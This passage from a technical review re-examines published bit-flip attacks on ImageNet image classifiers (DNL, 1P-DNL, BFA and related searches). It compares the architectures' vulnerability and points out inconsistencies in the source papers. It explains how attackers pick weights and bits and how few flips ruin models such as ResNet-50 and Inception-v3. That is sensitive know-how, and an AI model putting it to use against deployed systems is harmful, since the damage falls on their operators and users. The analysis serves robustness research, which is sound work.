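| SqueezeNet | 2 | 56.8 | 40.0–73.6 | 27.1 | 18.1–36.1 |
| RegNetY | 7 | 53.8 | 36.6–66.6 | 55.3 | 40.5–66.6 |
| EfficientNet | 8 | 48.2 | 7.8–82.4 | 53.4 | 12.2–89.6 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 43.5 | – | 15.7 | – |
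| EfficientNetV2 | 3 | 42.1 | 26.9–50.0 | 26.3 | 7.5–53.7 |
| ResNet | 5 | 38.7 | 19.7–58.1 | 52.8 | 20.2–99.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 34.4 | 15.5–53.2 | 59.2 | 23.3–79.9 |

Models in the same family tend to suffer similar damage from DNL. Family accounts for about 65% of the variance in mAR10, compared with an average of about 26% if the models were shuffled among the families at random. Most of the variation within families comes from the EfficientNets, where B5 has an mAR10 of 7.8 and B3 has 82.4.

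The models differ widely in robustness. A single DNL flip removes at least 90% of the accuracy of five models: MnasNet 0.5, both ShuffleNets, ViT-B/16 and ViT-Tiny. Six models, including ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-Base, lose less than 60% even after ten flips. These differences don't prove that architecture is responsible, because models in the same family often share a training recipe as well as a design.

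Galil and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's number of weights and the damage it suffers, and the results within individual families are consistent with this. Among the ResNets, mAR10 under DNL is 38.6 for 18 layers, 58.1 for 34, 31.8 for 50, 45.5 for 101 and 19.7 for 152. In the RegNetY family, the smallest model is the least damaged, but the third largest is the most damaged.

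### How much the gradient pass helps

Galil and colleagues write that second-order information "consistently amplifies the attack's damage" compared with selection by magnitude alone. The individual results are much more mixed:

| mAR10 under 1P-DNL compared with DNL | Count | Models |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 points higher | 13 | ResNet-50; Inception-v3; all four ConvNeXts; EfficientNet-B0, B2, B4 and B5; MobileNetV2; MobileNetV3-Small; RegNetY-800MF |
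| Within 5 points | 23 | The other four ResNets; all four VGGs; six RegNetYs; four vision transformers; EfficientNet-B7; EfficientNetV2-M; MnasNet 0.5; MobileNetV3-Large; ShuffleNetV2 0.5 |
| More than 5 points lower | 12 | AlexNet; GoogLeNet; EfficientNet-B1, B3 and B6; EfficientNetV2-S and L; MnasNet 1.0; ShuffleNetV2 1.0; both SqueezeNets; ViT-B/16 |

The extra gradient information makes the attack clearly stronger on 13 models and clearly weaker on 12. The mean mAR10 over all 48 models rises only from 61.7 to 63.2, mostly because of ResNet-50. Without ResNet-50, the mean rises from 62.3 to 62.5.

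The claim of a consistent improvement probably comes from Galil and colleagues' use of box plots, which show the spread of the 48 results for each method but not how any particular model changed. The median mAR10 rises from 58.5 with DNL to about 66 with 1P-DNL, but the median change for a model is zero. Both are possible because the models in the middle of the two distributions are different.

They also describe the gain as largest when the attacker can flip only a few bits. With a single flip, 1P-DNL does more damage than DNL by over five points on ten models, and less damage by over five points on another ten. Some of these changes are enormous:

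| Model | Accuracy lost to one DNL flip (%) | Accuracy lost to one 1P-DNL flip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 99.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.4 | 99.8 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 55.7 | 99.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.3 | 41.0 |
| ShuffleNetV2 1.0 | 93.9 | 47.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.2 | 17.2 |

On average, the gradient pass adds 0.9 points at one flip. Leave out ResNet-50, and it subtracts one point.

Family also predicts this change much less well than it predicts vulnerability in general. It accounts for about 33% of the variance in the difference between the two methods, not far above the 26% expected from random grouping. Knowing that a model is a MobileNet is enough to predict that a few flips will ruin it, but which method does more damage can vary within a family. Among the eight EfficientNets, 1P-DNL is clearly stronger on four and clearly weaker on three.

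### Why some models show no difference

For 15 of the 48 models, mAR10 is the same under both methods to one decimal place. These are ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, all four VGGs, five of the RegNetYs and four of the five vision transformers. Their whole curves also match, apart from occasional differences of 0.1. Two different sets of damaged weights would be very unlikely to produce such similar losses at every step, so the two methods almost certainly flipped the same weights.

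This happens when gradients are small. The 1P-DNL score is the weight's magnitude plus a gradient term, and if the gradient term is close to zero, only the magnitude is left. The term doesn't have to vanish completely. It only has to be smaller than the gaps between the largest weights. Here is an invented example with three weights:

| Weight | Magnitude | Gradient term | 1P-DNL score |
|---|---|---|---|
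| A | 1.30 | 0.001 | 1.301 |
| B | 1.21 | 0.002 | 1.212 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.015 | 1.215 |

DNL flips A, then B, then C, while 1P-DNL flips A, then C, then B. The two methods do the same damage after one flip and after three, but different damage after two.

Several of the published curves show this pattern. For ResNet-152, the two methods differ by more than 0.1 only at six flips, where DNL removes 20.8% of the accuracy and 1P-DNL removes 25.9%. For ResNet-101 they differ only at eight and nine flips, and for RegNetY-400MF only at six and nine. In each of these three models, both methods probably flipped the same ten weights in a slightly different order. Including them, the gradients made little or no difference in 18 models.

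1P-DNL made essentially the same selection as DNL in ResNet-18, 34, 101 and 152, so their almost identical scores under the two methods aren't evidence that they resist gradient-guided selection. The survey doesn't test how these models respond to any other selection.

The gradients are probably small because 1P-DNL uses the slope of the sum of all the logits. As the previous section explained, training with ordinary cross-entropy tends to produce a final layer in which this sum hardly changes, so its slope is close to zero for every earlier weight. Anyone with the checkpoints could test this by averaging the final-layer weights over the 1,000 classes. The average should be close to zero if this explanation is right.

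When gradients do matter, the results can be erratic. On EfficientNet-B4, 1P-DNL removes 90.4% of the accuracy with three flips but only 40.2% with four. Seven flips remove 99.9%, eight remove 9.2%, and ten remove 99.9% again.

The published algorithm ranks the weights once and flips the top *k*, so going from seven flips to eight should add one flip and leave the other seven in place. If the program did this, the eighth flip repaired nearly all the damage and the tenth brought it back. It seems more likely that the program drew a new random input for each number of flips and so selected different weights each time. EfficientNet-B1, B5 and B6 have similar jumps. Galil and colleagues found very little variation between random inputs, but they tested only five architectures, which included none of these four models. So for the EfficientNets, even a fairly large difference in mAR10 could be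 due to chance.

### ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and GoogLeNet

The next table shows the percentage of accuracy that the three most relevant models lose.

| Flips | ResNet-50, DNL | ResNet-50, 1P-DNL | Inception-v3, DNL | Inception-v3, 1P-DNL | GoogLeNet, DNL | GoogLeNet, 1P-DNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 99.4 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 87.3 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 99.8 | 2.0 | 55.5 | 87.3 | 42.9 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 99.8 | 5.9 | 76.1 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
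| 5 | 40.4 | 99.9 | 56.9 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 56.1 |
| 8 | 40.8 | 99.9 | 89.2 | 66.2 | 98.3 | 91.0 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 93.6 |
| mAR10 | 31.8 | 99.8 | 52.1 | 71.3 | 93.0 | 77.1 |

ResNet-50 is the clearest case in the survey. Its mAR10 is the eighth lowest under DNL but the second highest under 1P-DNL, behind only MobileNetV2. The difference between the two scores is 68 points, the largest of any model. EfficientNet-B5 has the next largest, at 43.

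Inception-v3 has little resistance to selection by magnitude. Its mAR10 under DNL is only slightly below the median for the 48 models, and ten flips remove about 97% of its accuracy under either DNL or 1P-DNL. With two flips, 1P-DNL removes more than half the accuracy, while DNL needs five. The higher mAR10 under 1P-DNL comes entirely from the first five flips. At eight and nine flips, DNL reduces accuracy by about 20 points more.

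The Inception-v3 result does not generalize to all Inception networks. In GoogLeNet, one flip chosen by magnitude removes 87% of the accuracy, and DNL reduces accuracy more than 1P-DNL at every number of flips except three and four. Both networks use parallel branches with different filter sizes, so these branches alone can't explain why Inception-v3 is more vulnerable to 1P-DNL.

ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows several features from vision transformers, fits the claim better than either family. It is the only family in which every model loses over five points more to 1P-DNL than to DNL. ConvNeXt-Large loses 4.5% of its accuracy to six DNL flips but 39.6% to the first flip chosen by 1P-DNL. Both SqueezeNets lose over 20 points less to 1P-DNL than to DNL. However, the survey includes only four ConvNeXts and two SqueezeNets, and the ConvNeXt checkpoints all have the same training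 label, so a shared training recipe could explain their results.

### The ResNet-50 checkpoint

The survey's ResNet-50 also had different training from its other ResNets. The checkpoints can be identified from their undamaged accuracy. timm's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* compares many versions of these networks, including a set trained with a newer recipe called A1:

| Network | Older torchvision weights (%) | A1 weights (%) | Survey (%) |
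|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 71.49 | 69.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.32 | 76.42 | 73.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 80.38 | 80.39 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.38 | 81.50 | 77.37 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.32 | 81.97 | 78.32 |

Four of the survey's networks match the accuracy of the older torchvision weights, while ResNet-50 matches that of the A1 training recipe. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights are a worse match, at 80.86%. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of 50 layers from that of the training recipe.

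The recipe's loss function is especially suspect. According to timm, A1 uses binary cross-entropy, which treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it doesn't tend to flatten the sum of the logits, because the network has to lower the logits of hundreds of wrong classes together. The slope that 1P-DNL uses can therefore be large.

So ResNet-50's result may have more to do with its training loss than with its layers. That would explain why one ResNet out of five behaves so differently. The loss can't explain the whole pattern in the survey, though, because torchvision trained MobileNetV2 with ordinary cross-entropy and 1P-DNL still changes its results dramatically.

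Other results in the paper suggest that the same architecture doesn't always resist magnitude selection either. Galil and colleagues report that five DNL flips removed at least 85% of the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers for textures, aircraft, food and cars, compared with 40% on ImageNet. They also attacked Mask R-CNN, a system that finds and outlines objects using features extracted by a ResNet-50. One DNL flip in the ResNet-50 reduced the system's average precision, a standard detection score, from 0.38 to 0.01.

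This Mask R-CNN's undamaged scores match those of a torchvision model whose feature extractor, according to PyTorch, started from a torchvision classifier. A ResNet-101 in the same system also fails after one flip, although the ResNet-101 classifier loses only 14%. Detection and classification are different tasks, and detection may be more fragile. Still, these results make it hard to believe that ResNet-50's robustness to magnitude selection comes from its architecture.

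On the paper's project page, Galil and colleagues report that two flips reduce ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.0%, and 76.1% is the accuracy of the older torchvision weights. If they ran 1P-DNL on those weights, ResNet-50 collapses under two quite different training recipes, which makes the loss a less convincing explanation. But they may have just quoted the usual accuracy for ResNet-50, since the paper's table starts from 80.4%.

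This would be easy to test, because timm lists 18 checkpoints of the standard ResNet-50, with accuracies between 76.1% and 81.2% at the usual image size. Running both methods on all 18 would show how much vulnerability varies when the architecture stays fixed. Running them on the ten checkpoints in the table above would show whether the jump is associated with depth or with the training recipe.

### Numbers that disagree

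For seven models, the undamaged accuracy differs between the two survey tables by more than rounding can explain. These are EfficientNet-B1, B2 and B4, the three EfficientNetV2s and ViT-B/16. The two figures for EfficientNet-B1, 77.43% and 80.39%, match neither of the checkpoints that PyTorch lists, at 78.6% and 79.8%. Some of the gaps are only 0.1 to 0.2 points and might come from a change in how the images were cropped or resized. Larger gaps suggest different weights.

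ViT-B/16 has an mAR10 of 99.5 under DNL and 79.8 under 1P-DNL, but the two results probably come from different checkpoints. Its starting accuracy also changed, from 84.53% to 85.10%, while the other four vision transformers had the same starting accuracy and identical results under both methods. The lower mAR10 is therefore weak evidence that gradients weakened the attack.

Without these seven models, 1P-DNL is clearly stronger on 11, clearly weaker on 8 and about the same on 22. This is a little more favourable than the full count, but 1P-DNL still isn't a consistent improvement.

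Somebody must have rounded or estimated the DNL results for EfficientNet-B6 and B7. The paper gives these losses to one decimal place, and all twenty end in 0 or 5, which would happen by chance about once in 10¹⁴ sets of real measurements. The losses for B6 climb from 30.0% after one flip to 97.0% after ten. For B7 they climb from zero to 25.0%, and the last four are exactly 10, 15, 20 and 25%. The paper doesn't explain these values. The project page gives B7 a loss of more than 95% after three flips, while the tables have 1.5% for DNL and 1.9% for 1P-DNL.

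The most important conflicts are between the survey and a smaller table in the same paper that compares DNL with other attacks:

| Model and method | Flips | Loss in the survey (%) | Loss in the comparison with other attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, DNL | 2 | 2.0 | 99.8 |
| Inception-v3, 1P-DNL | 3 | 76.1 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-50, DNL | 8 | 40.8 | 99.7 |
| AlexNet, 1P-DNL | 10 | 50.8 | 93.2 |

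In the smaller table, DNL ruins Inception-v3 with two flips and 1P-DNL does so with three. If these counts are right, Inception-v3 is extremely vulnerable to magnitude selection and the claim about it is wrong. The survey is probably more reliable here, because its figures of 96.8% after ten flips and an mAR10 of 52.1 also appear in a third table, which compares sign flips with exponent flips.

For ResNet-50, the third table matches the comparison instead of the survey. It lists a loss of 99.7% after ten DNL flips and an mAR10 of 52.7, while the survey lists 51.9% and 31.8. The comparison agrees with the survey to within 0.1 points after one flip and after five, so the results seem to diverge after the fifth. The difference is odd because DNL always picks the same weights on a given checkpoint, and the paper doesn't explain it. With the higher figures, ResNet-50 would no longer be among the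 most resistant models under DNL. The gradient pass would still add 47 points to its mAR10, more than for any other model in the survey.

The weight format in the smaller table is also unclear. The main text describes a version of the table as a comparison on networks with eight-bit integer weights, while the appendix presents many of the same numbers as results for full-precision networks. These descriptions can't both be right, since an eight-bit integer weight has no separate sign bit to flip.

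Galil and colleagues also make a small counting error. They write that 43 of the 48 models lose more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips, but each table contains 42 such models. They have released their code, so other researchers can rerun the survey and settle most of these questions.

### The missing comparison of second-order scores

None of these results directly compares magnitude scores with second-order scores, because 1P-DNL combines the two. Galil and colleagues did compare them directly, testing all 48 models with seven scores, including plain magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage, magnitude times gradient, and 1P-DNL with and without its second-order term. But they published the results only as a box plot, so readers can't tell which kind of score does more damage to ResNet-50 or Inception-v3.

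The 1P-DNL results can't fill this gap. If every gradient in a network became a thousand times smaller, ranking the weights by magnitude times gradient would give the same order, because every score would shrink by the same factor. But the 1P-DNL ranking would become almost identical to the magnitude ranking. ResNet-18, with its identical curves, could therefore be very vulnerable to a pure gradient score, and the published tables would look the same. The box plot summarises 336 values of mAR10, one for each model and score. Publishing those values would show which kind of score damages each model more.

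## Experiments that change which bits are flipped

Comparing two checkpoints doesn't separate the effects of architecture, training recipe and luck. Galil and colleagues also ran experiments that avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and changing one choice about the flips. They varied whether the weights were chosen at random, which layers they came from, whether they shared a kernel, and which bit was flipped. Any of these choices can make a model that seemed robust appear fragile.

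### Random sign flips

The mildest test flips the signs of randomly chosen weights. Galil and colleagues found that many of the 48 models tolerated even 100,000 of these flips, but 16 lost at least half their accuracy. They don't name those 16.

A formula in *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) helps to explain the difference. Take a unit with output *y* = Σ*wᵢxᵢ*, and suppose faults corrupt each weight independently. If Γᵢ is the average value of the corrupted weight and Ωᵢ the average of its square, the expected squared error in the output is

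$$\sum_i x_i^2\left(\Omega_i-\Gamma_i^2\right)+\Big(\sum_i x_i(\Gamma_i-w_i)\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is random scatter and the second is a systematic shift. If each sign flips with probability *p*, then Γᵢ = (1 − 2*p*)*wᵢ* and Ωᵢ = *wᵢ*², so the error becomes

$$4p(1-p)\sum_i x_i^2w_i^2+4p^2y^2 .$$

When the products *wᵢxᵢ* vary independently around zero, the sum of their squares is about as large as *y*² on average. The whole expression is then roughly 4*py*², which makes the typical error 2√*p* times the typical output. For 100,000 flips this gives:

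| Network | Weights | Share flipped | Typical error in a unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 million | 8% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 0.4% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 198 million | 0.05% | 4.5% |

These are rough figures for a single layer, and errors can also build up from layer to layer. But they show that 100,000 flips are a much larger perturbation for a small network. The survey includes 14 networks with fewer than 7 million weights, and many of the 16 fragile models are probably among them. Flipping the same share of weights in every model would compare architectures more fairly.

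Random flips also land mostly in later layers, because most of the weights are there. In ResNet-50, 100,000 random flips would reverse only about 37 of the 9,408 stem weights. If ResNet-50 is one of the 32 more tolerant models, it survives dozens of flips in its stem, and being in an early layer isn't enough to make a weight critical. Random flips confined to the first ten layers would test this directly. Galil and colleagues report a similar control for language models but not for image classifiers.

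### Layer position

The choice of layers can matter a lot in ShuffleNetV2, a small network designed for phones. In each of several tests, Galil and colleagues flipped its largest weights from a different range of layers. The table gives the percentage of accuracy lost in each test.

| Range of layers | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
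| First 100 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| First 10 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| First layer only | 59.5 | 53.7 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| Last 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Last 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.14 |

A loss of 0.13% is about 45 of the 50,000 validation images. On this evidence ShuffleNetV2 would be one of the most robust networks in the survey, yet with the ten-layer limit it is one of the most fragile. The checkpoint, the score and the type of flip are the same in both cases. ShuffleNetV2's largest weights lie late in the network, where flipping them has little effect.

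A model may seem to resist bit flips in its largest weights only because its critical weights are elsewhere. In the first ten layers of ResNet-50, for example, a single flip does far more damage when gradients help to choose the weight. Rescaling can also move the large weights to other layers without changing what the network computes, so their location may not be a property of the architecture.

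Late flips do little damage because a weight in the final layer affects the logit of only one class. Lowering that logit can cause new errors only on images of that class, about 0.1% of the validation set. Raising it could do more harm, but only if it exceeded the correct class's logit on many images. By contrast, an early convolutional weight acts at every position in the image, and all the later layers depend on the result. The experiment tested only the largest weights in each range, so it doesn't rule out serious damage from smaller late weights.

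For most of the 48 models, the largest weights are already in early layers. Galil and colleagues tried limiting the flips to the first one, two, three, five or ten layers, and every limit did more damage than choosing by magnitude from the whole network. They settled on ten for simplicity.

It isn't clear what counts as a layer here. ShuffleNetV2 has 56 convolutions and one fully connected layer, so limiting the choice to the first 100 layers should make no difference, but the results change slightly. Batch normalisations may count as layers too, in which case "the first ten layers" could contain only about five convolutions.

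A caption on the Galil and colleagues project page goes further, describing "early-layer targeting dominating architecture choice in determining susceptibility". This is true of ShuffleNetV2, but the survey applied the ten-layer limit to every model and mAR10 still ranged from about 8 to almost 100.

### Model size

Galil and colleagues based their claim that size has no clear correlation with vulnerability on plots of five families. They add that most models collapse at similar levels whatever their scale. These are the percentages lost after ten DNL flips, with each family in order of size:

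| Family | Loss, smallest to largest model (%) | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 70.6, 76.3, 51.9, 72.0, 32.4 | −0.50 |
| RegNetY | 64.1, 65.8, 78.7, 85.5, 91.8, 82.9, 99.5 | +0.89 |
| EfficientNet | 95.8, 99.3, 97.1, 98.6, 97.8, 22.2, 97.0, 25.0 | −0.48 |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1, 76.9, 28.4, 61.5 | 0 |
| ViT with 16 × 16 patches | 99.7, 65.5, 99.8 | +0.50 |

A rank correlation of +1 would mean that larger models always lose more, and −1 would mean that they always lose less. The sign of the correlation differs among the five families, which supports the first claim. The second claim is wrong, because the losses range from 22% to nearly 100%. The plot for 1P-DNL also omits EfficientNet-B7, the largest model in its family and the one that loses least to that attack, at 27%.

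RegNetY is the exception. Its larger models lose more, with only one real departure from that order. If seven models were ordered at random, a correlation this strong in either direction would appear about once in 80 tries. Because any of the five families could have shown one by chance, the result is suggestive but not convincing.

The plots also leave out most of the smallest networks in the survey. The 14 models with fewer than 7 million weights are more fragile on average, with a mean mAR10 of 81 under DNL, compared with 54 for the other 34. However, many of these small models use depthwise convolutions, and the four VGGs are fragile despite having over 130 million weights each, so the difference may come from design instead of size.

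There is little reason to expect total size to matter here, because DNL changes only early layers and a larger model often has most of its extra weights in later ones. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have identically shaped layers up to the tenth convolution, and both checkpoints appear to be older torchvision weights. Ten flips removed 72% of ResNet-101's accuracy and 32% of ResNet-152's. Either the extra layers in ResNet-152 reduce the effect of the flips, or the two training runs produced different values in the early weights, but one checkpoint of each model isn't enough to tell which.

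### Several flips in one kernel

DNL flips at most one weight per kernel to avoid cancellation. If *y* = Σ*wₖxₖ* is a kernel's response to an image patch, flipping weights *i* and *j* changes it by

$$\Delta y=-2\,(w_ix_i+w_jx_j).$$

The two parts cancel on any patch where *wᵢxᵢ* and *wⱼxⱼ* have opposite signs. Averaged over many patches, the second flip adds

$$4\left(w_j^2S_{jj}+2w_iw_jS_{ij}\right)$$

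to the squared error, where *Sᵢⱼ* is the average of *xᵢxⱼ*. The first part is always positive. The second, the cross-term, is negative when the weights have opposite signs and the inputs tend to have the same sign. If *Sᵢᵢ* = *Sⱼⱼ* = 1 and *Sᵢⱼ* = *r*, the second flip reduces the error whenever |*wⱼ*| is less than 2*r*|*wᵢ*|.

Here are the possibilities when the first weight is 2 and *r* = 0.9:

| Second flip | Total squared error |
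|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| A weight of −2 in the same kernel | 3.2 |
| A weight of 2 in the same kernel | 60.8 |
| A weight of 2 in a kernel feeding another channel | 32 |

The rule makes sense for edge detectors, whose large weights have opposite signs. In a kernel that averages neighbouring pixels, the large weights have the same sign, and a second flip there would do more damage than one elsewhere. Galil and colleagues replace *Sᵢⱼ* with the covariance of the inputs, which equals *Sᵢⱼ* only when the inputs average zero. After a ReLU no input is negative, so *Sᵢⱼ* can't be negative, and weights of opposite sign never reinforce each other.

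Their first example is the recovery in MobileNetV3-Large, where a third flip in an already damaged kernel reduced the loss from 81.3% to 47.0%. Flipping the next weight from a different kernel instead raised the loss to 94.0%. Their second example is RegNetY-16GF, where six flips caused a 74.2% loss and a seventh, in the same kernel as an earlier one, reduced it to 66.5%.

The rule doesn't prevent all cancellation. In the survey's results for RegNetY-16GF, where every flip is in a separate kernel, the loss still falls from 74.2% after six flips to 69.5% after eight. In 19 of the 48 models, at least one extra DNL flip lowers the loss by more than a percentage point. This is expected because the derivation applies to any two weights whose products go into the same sum. A filter adds its kernels' outputs into a single channel, and the next layer adds channels together.

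### Sign flips and exponent flips

Galil and colleagues also compared sign flips with flips of the highest exponent bit in 11 image models. What an exponent flip does depends on the size of the weight. The highest bit is 0 for weights smaller than 2 in absolute value and 1 for the rest, which gives three cases in FP32:

| Absolute value of the weight | Effect of flipping the highest exponent bit |
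|---|---|
| Below 1 | Multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ |
| From 1 to just below 2 | Makes it infinite or "not a number" |
| 2 or more | Makes it practically zero |

Shrinking a weight towards zero changes it by less than its magnitude, while a sign flip changes it by twice its magnitude, as *RangeGuard* (2026) also reports for bfloat16.

Experiments confirm that the direction of a bit flip matters. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues found that only flips from 0 to 1 caused severe damage in small networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where errors from 0 to 1 sharply reduced performance and errors from 1 to 0 changed it little.

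In the ImageNet results, one sign flip can ruin several of the 48 models, even though it changes a weight by a limited amount. Hong and colleagues also concluded that this limit prevents sign flips from causing severe damage, but that isn't true in general.

The next table gives mAR10 for the 11 models. For four of them, the survey and the bit comparison give different results for sign flips, though they should agree.

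| Model | Sign flips, survey | Sign flips, bit comparison | Exponent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 47.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 34.5 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 88.4 | 88.4 | 70.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71.2 | 77.7 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 58.1 | 76.3 | 92.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 99.9 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 48.6 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 43.5 | 36.0 |
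| ResNet-18 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.8 | 52.7 | 65.5 |

Some of the mismatches look like copying errors. The 77.7 for EfficientNet-B0 is also its undamaged accuracy, and the 76.3 for ResNet-34 is the survey's figure for its loss after ten flips. For RegNetY-16GF, the exponent figure is the same as the survey's sign figure, so it may not be an exponent result.

The order of the models changes drastically between sign flips and exponent flips, whichever sign figures one uses. Inception-v3 and ResNet-18 are in the more robust half under sign flips but are the two most fragile under exponent flips. EfficientNet-B0 goes from fairly fragile to the most robust. The rank correlation between the two kinds of flip is about −0.25 with the survey's sign figures and −0.35 with the others. With only 11 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

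Galil and colleagues write that sign flips typically cause more disruption than exponent flips in image models. In the survey's figures, the averages are almost equal, at 65.0 for sign flips and 64.5 for exponent flips. Exponent flips do clearly more damage to the three ResNets and Inception-v3. If both tests used the same weights, as seems likely, then DNL finds important weights in these four networks, but reversing their signs changes them too little to do much harm.

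The size of the largest weights may explain much of the reordering. If a model's ten largest weights are all at least 2, exponent flips only delete them, which would fit EfficientNet-B0's loss of only 37% after ten flips. If the largest weight is below 2, the first flip can destroy the model, as in ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. AlexNet loses 99.8% after ten exponent flips but has an average of only 36.0, so its collapse can't have come before the eighth flip. Its first several flips may hit weights above 2, and the next a weight below 2.

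The signs of the flipped weights might also explain the mild cases. Hong and colleagues found positive weights more vulnerable than negative ones. In a layer whose inputs are never negative, a huge negative weight makes the output hugely negative, and a following ReLU sets it to zero. This silences a channel instead of passing enormous numbers to later layers. It might explain why ResNet-50 loses 71% after ten exponent flips, which is more than one would expect from deleted weights but less than from a complete collapse. Checking the size and sign of each flipped weight would distinguish between the two explanations.

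If the explanation based on size is right, the exponent results provide little evidence about architecture. Multiplying a filter by 1.1 could raise its largest weight from 1.9 to 2.1, and batch normalisation could cancel the change exactly. The network would compute the same function, but an exponent flip in that weight would now cause mild rather than catastrophic damage.

### What "robust architecture" can mean

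One could call an architecture robust if it loses little accuracy under one specified perturbation, but the description then has to include which bit is flipped, the number format, the rule for choosing weights and the number of flips. For example, ShuffleNetV2 is robust to flips in the largest weights across the whole network but fragile to flips in the largest weights of its early layers. Several separately trained checkpoints would have to show the same result before one could attribute it to the architecture rather than to a single training run.

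A stricter definition would require a model to withstand every perturbation tested, and hardly any of the 11 models come close. Nine have a worst mAR10 above 80 across DNL, 1P-DNL and exponent flips. The exceptions are RegNetY-16GF, whose exponent result is doubtful, and AlexNet, which has the lowest worst score at 43.5. AlexNet is also the least accurate model in the survey, and ten exponent flips still destroy its accuracy.

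## Searched bit-flip attacks across architectures

DNL and 1P-DNL score every weight once, on the undamaged network, and flip the highest-scoring weights. A searched attack flips one bit, measures how much worse the network performs, and uses the damaged network to choose the next bit. These attacks reduce ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 to chance accuracy within a few flips, and they produce a different ranking of architectures by fragility than DNL does.

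### How a search differs from a ranking

Most later work builds on the Bit-Flip Attack (BFA), which Rakin, He and Fan introduced in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). BFA works on networks with integer weights, and it needs those weights and a batch of images (256 by default for ImageNet). It doesn't need labels, because it treats the undamaged network's outputs as the correct answers. At each step, BFA calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every stored bit. It picks the most promising bit in each layer, flips it, measures the loss on the batch and restores the bit. It then keeps the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the process on the damaged network. Thirteen flips chosen this way lowered an eight-bit ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point.

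Measuring again after each flip matters because flips interact. Here is an invented example:

| Flipped weights | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| A | 3.0 |
| B | 2.8 |
| C | 1.0 |
| A and B | 2.0 |
| A and C | 7.0 |

Even a perfect ranking of single flips would choose A and B, which together do less harm than A alone. A search flips A, measures B and C again, and picks C. It would also have skipped the third flip in MobileNetV3-Large, which undid part of the damage when flips were selected by magnitude. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found in *DeepHammer* that extra flips outside a searched set weakened the attack, so the flips in the set work as a combination.

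The search can still miss harmful flips. It adds one flip at a time, so it can overlook two flips that do harm only together. It also uses slopes to choose one candidate per layer and measures the loss only for those candidates.

The search nominates candidates without regard to a weight's magnitude. In an eight-bit weight with scale *s*, the top bit counts for 128 steps, so the slope of the loss with respect to that bit has size 128*s*|*g*|, where *g* is the slope with respect to the weight. This is at least twice the size of the slope for any other bit in the same weight. Since all weights in a layer share the same *s*, the search usually nominates the top bit of a weight with a very large |*g*|. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021) observed in *ZeBRA* that searched flips tend to turn small weights into large ones, for example from 0 to −128. DNL would never choose a weight of zero, and a sign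 flip would leave it unchanged.

BFA doesn't calculate second derivatives either. Its success shows that slopes and repeated measurement find damaging bits, but it isn't evidence for second-order scores.

### Flips needed by each network

Later studies changed the attacker's data, constraints, goal or search method. In ZeBRA, Park and colleagues replaced the real images with synthetic ones. They started from noise and adjusted it until the network assigned each image to a chosen class and the signals inside the network matched the averages stored in its batch normalisation layers. Yao and colleagues restricted the search to bits they could actually flip in a test computer's memory. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, used the search to make the network assign images to a class of the attacker's choice. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited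 Bits*, solved for all the flips together instead of choosing bits one by one.

The table shows how many flips each attack needed. All the networks are ImageNet classifiers with eight-bit integer weights.

| | BFA, 2019 | BFA, 2021 rerun | ZeBRA | DeepHammer | T-BFA | Single-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping rule** | Accuracy below 0.2% | Accuracy of 0.2% | Accuracy of 0.2% | Accuracy close to 0.1% | All images in one chosen class | One image in a chosen class |
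| **Figure given** | Median of 5 runs | Mean of 50 runs | Mean of 50 runs | Fewest found | Mean of 3 runs | Mean of 1,000 images |
| AlexNet | 17 | – | – | – | – | – |
| VGG-11 | – | 16.5 | 8.5 | – | – | – |
| VGG-16 | – | – | – | – | – | 69.9 |
| SqueezeNet | – | – | – | 18 | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 24 | 32.6 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 23 | 21.0 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 23 | – | – |
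| Inception-v3 | – | 3.2 | 2.5 | – | – | – |
| ShuffleNetV2 1.0 | – | 3.6 | 3.0 | – | – | – |
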